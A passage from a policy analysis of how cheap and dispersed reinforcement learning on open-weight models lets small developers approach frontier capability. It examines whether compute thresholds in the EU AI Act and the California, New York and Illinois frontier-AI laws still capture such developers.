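The scores have margins of several points, so the three models are practically tied. xAI used more than seven times as much compute as OpenAI and got no measurable advantage from it. Moonshot matched both within seven months, with about 9% of GPT-5's compute and little more than 1% of Grok 4's. (Epoch AI's figure for K2.5 is twice the one behind the earlier estimates of Cursor's spending, which would double them.)

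General improvements in efficiency can't explain a catch-up that fast. If a leader uses R times as much compute as a follower, and everyone's training becomes e times as efficient each year, the follower reaches the leader's old score after log(R) / log(e) years. With R at 11 and e at an assumed 3, that takes a little over two years. K2.5 matched GPT-5 in less than six months. For efficiency alone to explain this, it would have to rise more than 150-fold a year. Much of the difference must have other causes, perhaps published methods, better data, answers copied from closed models, or training aimed at the kinds of question the index contains. CAISI's private test suggests that such targeted training is at least part of the explanation.

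Compute hasn't kept any single company in first place either. In Epoch AI's table, Google had the highest score in November 2025, OpenAI in December, Google again in February and OpenAI again in March. Each new leader beat the previous one by about a point. The companies with the most compute have still held the lead as a group.

### Whom dispersal helps more

Frontier labs can also disperse rollouts, and they already own suitable machines. A lab that serves millions of customers keeps enough GPUs for its busiest hours, so some are idle when most users are asleep. The lab could run rollouts on those GPUs until demand returns.

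It is unclear how much the labs already use idle serving capacity for research. Anthropic's projected spending for 2025 implies about $2.7 billion for serving customers and $4.1 billion for research computing. If a fifth of the serving capacity were idle on average, using it for research would add computing worth roughly $540 million a year, or 13% of the research budget. A small developer of a large model saves 12–21% by scattering rollouts across several clouds, so its budget buys 1.14 to 1.27 times as much. If the lab uses its idle capacity and the small developer scatters its rollouts, the ratio between their effective budgets hardly changes.

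Even if the leaders did nothing, a saving of that size on the whole training budget would shorten the follower's lag by only one to two and a half weeks, at the catch-up rate in the K2.5 comparison.

Leaders also benefit from spreading training over several clusters. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish this from training on machines that a community contributes, and note that policy debates often confuse the two. Microsoft, Google and others are building linked data centres for multi-cluster training. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* examines a pretraining run a hundred times the size of Grok 4's, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The private fibre network linking the sites would cost about $410 million, compared with roughly $90 billion to build the data centres, and splitting the run would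 make training at most 5% slower. Rollouts would be easier to split than pretraining.

According to Epoch AI, companies still prefer to build one large campus as long as they can find the power for it. They have little reason to train over the ordinary internet, since they can afford more efficient data centres. Google DeepMind and Meta have nevertheless published a good deal of research on such methods, and Epoch AI cites reusing older hardware as one motive.

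Open developers have one advantage over closed labs. They plan to publish their weights anyway, so they can send them to strangers' gaming cards, which a lab that keeps its weights secret can't do. But gaming cards hold only small models, so the advantage disappears well before frontier size.

### Time, cost and market position

A lead in time is the number of months before a rival has the same capability. Dispersing RL does little to shorten it, because the RL itself is usually quick. DeepSeek's two RL runs for R1 took less than 12 days in total. A small team spends far more of the lag waiting for a company to publish a strong base model, and then needs time for its own development. It can still catch up within one field, as Cursor did in coding.

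The closed labs are already behind on cost for capabilities a few months old, at least in the prices they charge. In AISI's tests, one run of the long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These are advertised prices, which include whatever margin or subsidy each company chooses. Dispersal can lower the cost of adapting a model like GLM-5.2 to a particular job, where small teams have had most of their successes. It doesn't make much difference to the cost of matching the newest models, which rises too fast.

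A company can keep its market position after losing its technical lead if it keeps its customers. Pilz and colleagues describe several ways this can happen. A leader may build its model into products that customers find hard to leave, use early profits to grow until its costs fall, or try to shut out smaller rivals. They also expected followers to specialise in fields where the leaders compete less, which is roughly what Ramp and Cursor did before SpaceX bought Cursor.

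The leading labs would lose revenue that pays for more compute if buyers decided that a four-month-old capability was good enough and paid less for it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that hardly anyone used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that took Anthropic's annualized revenue past $65 billion. They see competition for customers increasing. Anthropic reached that revenue while open-weight models were only about four months behind, so a short lag has not yet stopped the leaders from earning the money for more compute. But a price war could reduce the margins that pay for the next data centre well before it reduced sales.

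The value of a few months' lead also depends on what the customer does with the model. A company that wants routine code can use a model with last summer's capability and save most of the price. A trading firm or legal team is trying to beat an opponent who may have the newest model, and Pilz and colleagues expect leaders to keep dominating such contests even when their advantage is slight.

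## Can rules aimed at a few large developers still work?

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States mostly decide which developers to regulate by how much compute they used for training, on the theory that dangerous models need a great deal of it and few companies can afford that much. But Kimi K2.5 matched GPT-5's index score in less than six months with about a tenth of the compute, and a firm that adds RL to an open-weight model may need very little.

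### Why regulators count compute

Large training sites are easy to spot. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* compares multi-gigawatt data centres to half of Manhattan, and Kryś and colleagues note that a few organisations control the sites used for frontier training. Only a few companies sell the chips, so officials can in principle count them.

Compute also works well as a legal test. Developers have to plan and reserve their hardware, so they know roughly how much they will use before training starts, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. The European Commission adds in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute reflects a model's size and the amount of its training data, and that developers can estimate it fairly easily. The Commission also calls compute an "imperfect proxy"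 for what a model can do.

### What the laws count

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider persuades the Commission otherwise. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold. It must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

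RL adds to a model's total training compute because the Commission generally counts all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities before release, including compute used to produce private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. RL rollouts seem to count too, even those the learner discards. Evaluations, failed experiments and the training of reward models don't count, and neither does the original training of a model whose answers the developer distils. A developer who starts from existing weights must add the compute behind them. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

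A firm that modifies someone else's model usually takes on no duties as a provider. Under the European Commission's rule of thumb, the firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which the Commission's *General FAQ* describes as exceptional. Its duties cover only the modification: it must document the changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the new training data. But if the original model carried systemic risk, the modified one does too, and its new provider takes on the full set of duties.

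Three American states have adopted a common template with a line ten times higher.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue test for the heaviest duties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the Commission | None | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year | January 2027 |
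| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million a year | January 2027, with outside audits from 2028 |

California's law covers developers of "frontier models". Its threshold of 10²⁶ operations counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. The most demanding duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply to developers that also pass the revenue test. The law addresses catastrophic risks, which include a model contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion in damage, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s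 SB 53*.

New York's original bill also required compute costs above $100 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that the final version follows California's definition instead, while Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) still lists the cost test. The disagreement probably matters little, because renting enough hardware for 10²⁶ operations would cost about $185 million at $2 per H100-hour and 30% of peak speed, which is already above the threshold. New York's amendments also define a large frontier developer by revenue instead of compute, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The law exempts academic research.

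Illinois went further in July 2026. Developers above the revenue line must hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All three states' laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the state can use their models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

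The revenue test keeps small developers out of the heaviest tier, whatever they train. But a company with large revenue is outside these laws if none of its models exceeds 10²⁶, because revenue matters only above that compute threshold.

### A firm that adds RL to an open model

Suppose a software firm downloads Kimi K2.5, trains it further for office work and sells the result in Europe and the United States. Epoch AI estimates that training K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of which is about 1.9 × 10²⁴. The table assumes that the firm pays $2 per H100-hour, that its GPUs run at 10% of peak speed, and that all their computation counts.

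| Spending on RL | RL compute | Compared with K2.5's training | Total with K2.5 | Position in the EU | Position in the three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1.8 × 10²³ | 3% | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | No duties as a model provider | Not covered |
| $15 million | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 47% | 8.5 × 10²⁴ | Provider, with duties for the modification | Not covered |
| $30 million | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 93% | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Above the systemic-risk line | Not covered |
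| $550 million | 9.9 × 10²⁵ | 17 times | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Above the systemic-risk line | Frontier developer |

With $1 million, the firm has no duties as a model provider anywhere, although it might have some under rules for the product it builds. It could spend ten times as much before the EU's one-third rule applied. Scattering the rollouts makes the operations cheaper but doesn't change any of these thresholds, because regulators count operations wherever they happen. To pass 10²⁵ operations in total, the firm needs about $23 million at a single site, or $18–21 million with the 12–21% saving estimated in earlier sections for models of this size.

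The $15 million case is uncertain because, for models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". The learner's work clearly qualifies, but rollouts may not, even though the learner can't make an update without them. If rollouts don't count and the learner trained on every one, it would do three-quarters of the arithmetic, and the firm's share would fall from 47% to 35%, still just above a third. Jaghouar and colleagues reported that rollouts for INTELLECT-2 took at least four times as many FLOP as learning. In those proportions, the firm's share would fall to about 9%, and it would have no duties despite spending the same money. Only the Commission or a court can settle whether rollouts count.

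Modifiers may also not know how much compute their base model used. If they can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the one-third rule with a fixed threshold, which is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a base with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. At the rates in the table, reaching the lower threshold costs only about $185,000. If INTELLECT-3's 740,000 GPU-hours ran at 10% of peak, Prime Intellect used eight times the lower threshold. It could probably estimate the base's compute, though, and if Z.ai trained GLM-4.5-Air on more than about 11 trillion tokens, the modification used less than a third of that compute. If a small team exceeded the applicable threshold but released its model under a genuinely open licence, it would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the data it had added.

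Cursor is a real example at the upper end. Based on Epoch AI's figure for K2.5, its base model, Composer 2.5 took about 1.9 to 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is above the European compute threshold and well below the American one of 10²⁶. Cursor's revenue was easily above the American revenue threshold, but that doesn't matter below the compute threshold.

The American laws are less clear about a firm that makes a small change to a model already above 10²⁶. The wording seems to favour the firm, because it covers those who trained the model or started to, and a firm that added 1% could argue that it did neither. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, seems to have assumed that the original developer would still report incidents. In a memorandum reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), she accepted that a developer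 might know little about an incident it reports if an unaffiliated third party had modified the model.

### Does dispersal put developers out of reach?

Kryś and colleagues think that community-run training could undermine some of the assumptions behind compute-based rules. Post-training works well over slow connections, so more people could help build advanced models, and a network with no central operator might leave nobody to hold responsible. They expect this to matter most if the companies that now publish weights stop doing so. Epoch AI does not expect internet training to catch up with the frontier this decade, but its projections also suggest a problem for fixed compute thresholds, since a network the size of Folding@home at its peak could pass the European threshold in about 50 days.

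Compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that such fears were overstated. Only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train frontier models, even across several sites. Governments could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers already record how much computing their customers use. But RL needs less communication than pretraining, which could weaken these arguments, according to the Transformer article. Epoch AI's Ege Erdil said researchers didn't yet understand RL well enough to know whether it would.

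The runs described so far support Heim and Pilz's view of the largest models. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP through RL alone, at 10% of peak speed, takes about 28 million H100-hours, or 11,600 GPUs running for 100 days. If the learner used 27% of those hours, it would need about 3,100 H100s on a fast network. A company renting that many GPUs leaves contracts and cloud records.

Dispersed RL also has an organiser. When several people or organisations build a model together, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, although it decides case by case. For INTELLECT-2, that would be Prime Intellect rather than the people who lent GPUs. The concern about networks that nobody runs would apply if participants coordinated the learning themselves, but no training system was fully decentralised when Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025.

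A $1 million run on K2.5 falls outside every law in the table whether it takes place in one building or in forty, so the gap comes much more from low-cost RL and free weights than from dispersal. In *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature anticipated this problem, finding that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, might pose significant catastrophic risks in future and need new legislation. The short lag that AISI measured in hacking skills makes that concern concrete.

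Compute thresholds also classify the strongest models poorly. Epoch AI's rough estimates put K2.5 below the European threshold, and GPT-5 well above it but below the American one.

A second weakness of the European rules is that the Commission compares a model with the most advanced models at the time, not with a fixed level of ability. A provider whose model passes 10²⁵ FLOP can therefore argue that the model is not among the most advanced, even if it can do everything that worried regulators a year earlier. The Commission can respond by adjusting the threshold or adding benchmarks, and California reviews its definitions every year.

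Fixed compute thresholds will also cover more models as training runs grow. Crowell & Moring cite a projection of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Epoch AI had already identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP, the lowest European threshold, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The Commission expects models above that threshold to count as general-purpose. The revenue test will probably do more than the compute threshold to keep the American rules focused on a few companies.

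### Models that think for longer

Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that training thresholds don't count the extra compute a model spends on longer reasoning. This problem has little to do with where training happens. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ by using 10,000 times as much inference. A user who wanted help with only a few dangerous tasks could afford that much inference.

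Ord doesn't conclude that governments should drop compute thresholds. Longer reasoning has limits and helps large models too, so the most capable systems will probably still be the ones with the most training compute. He suggests a lower threshold, such as 10²⁴ FLOP, for models post-trained for long reasoning. Epoch AI's estimates imply that this would cover DeepSeek-R1 and K2.5, but Ord warns that a second threshold would make the rules more complicated and blur a clear boundary.

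He also considers testing what models can do, which the EU's power to designate models already allows and California's law does not. Another option is to regulate companies instead of individual models. The American revenue thresholds partly do this, but they would not cover a small firm with a dangerous model.

The inference used in RL happens during training, so it counts towards the European total. Ord worries that a lab could keep improving a model in private, because oversight under the AI Act begins when the model reaches the European market. The Commission's guidelines narrow that gap somewhat. A provider may have to notify the Commission before training ends, and internal use can count as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others. Illinois requires large developers to address the risks of using frontier models internally, according to LegiScan's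 *IL SB0315* (2026).

### The case for shared training

Some supporters of decentralised training think it makes AI safer. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) proposes networks whose contributors earn a share in the model they train. The network would split the weights among its members so that nobody could copy the whole model for less than the cost of training it again. Long argues that open participation, shared governance and wide access would reduce risk compared with today's closed labs, where a few executives make the decisions.

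He also names the main objection, which is that no single participant could stop a model the network had trained together. He calls this the "No-Off Problem". His safety claim therefore depends on the members governing the model well, and nobody had built such a network at frontier scale when he wrote. The network he describes also differs from dispersed RL as developers practise it now, where whoever runs the learner can stop the run and the developer ends up with a complete set of weights to keep or publish.

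Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralisation. Contributors could train on private data without handing it over, and wider ownership could keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They take no position on whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and propose judging community training by how much danger it adds beyond what people can already do. If community training stays well behind the frontier and defences keep up, they think governments may not need to intervene. By that standard, most of the small RL runs in the earlier sections add little danger, since anyone could already download the models they started from.

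### Who regulators can still find

The few companies that publish strong base models have the most influence over what small teams can build. They can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, and under the AI Act an open licence doesn't exempt them if the model carries systemic risk. Many of these companies are in China, but the Act applies to any provider that places a model on the European market, and providers based outside the EU must appoint a representative there if their models carry systemic risk.

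Cloud companies know who rents their machines and how much each customer uses. Heim and Pilz suggest that governments could set up a programme for cloud companies to share this information with one another. GPU marketplaces also hold account and payment records, but they deal with far more suppliers and customers, and their cheapest cards suit only small models. Applying the same rule to both would burden thousands of card owners for little benefit.

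Regulators may learn the most about small training runs from hosted RL services. A provider such as Prime Intellect receives the customer's tasks and scoring rules, so it can see what the customer is training a model to do. Cloud companies that rent out bare GPUs normally can't. None of the laws above gives hosted RL services a specific role. The Commission leaves open whether the service or its customer is modifying the model, but suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor.

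In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends that governments regulating models also require owners to register computing clusters above set levels of compute or memory. Rahman wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk.

Rules on chip sales don't depend on how a developer later arranges its GPUs. Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to stay useful, because low-communication methods change where developers can train, not how much compute they need. They suggest that the controls focus more on memory speed and the links between chips in a server, both of which also limit dispersed RL. Such controls would do little to prevent the $1 million run, which needs fewer than 60 GPUs for a year.
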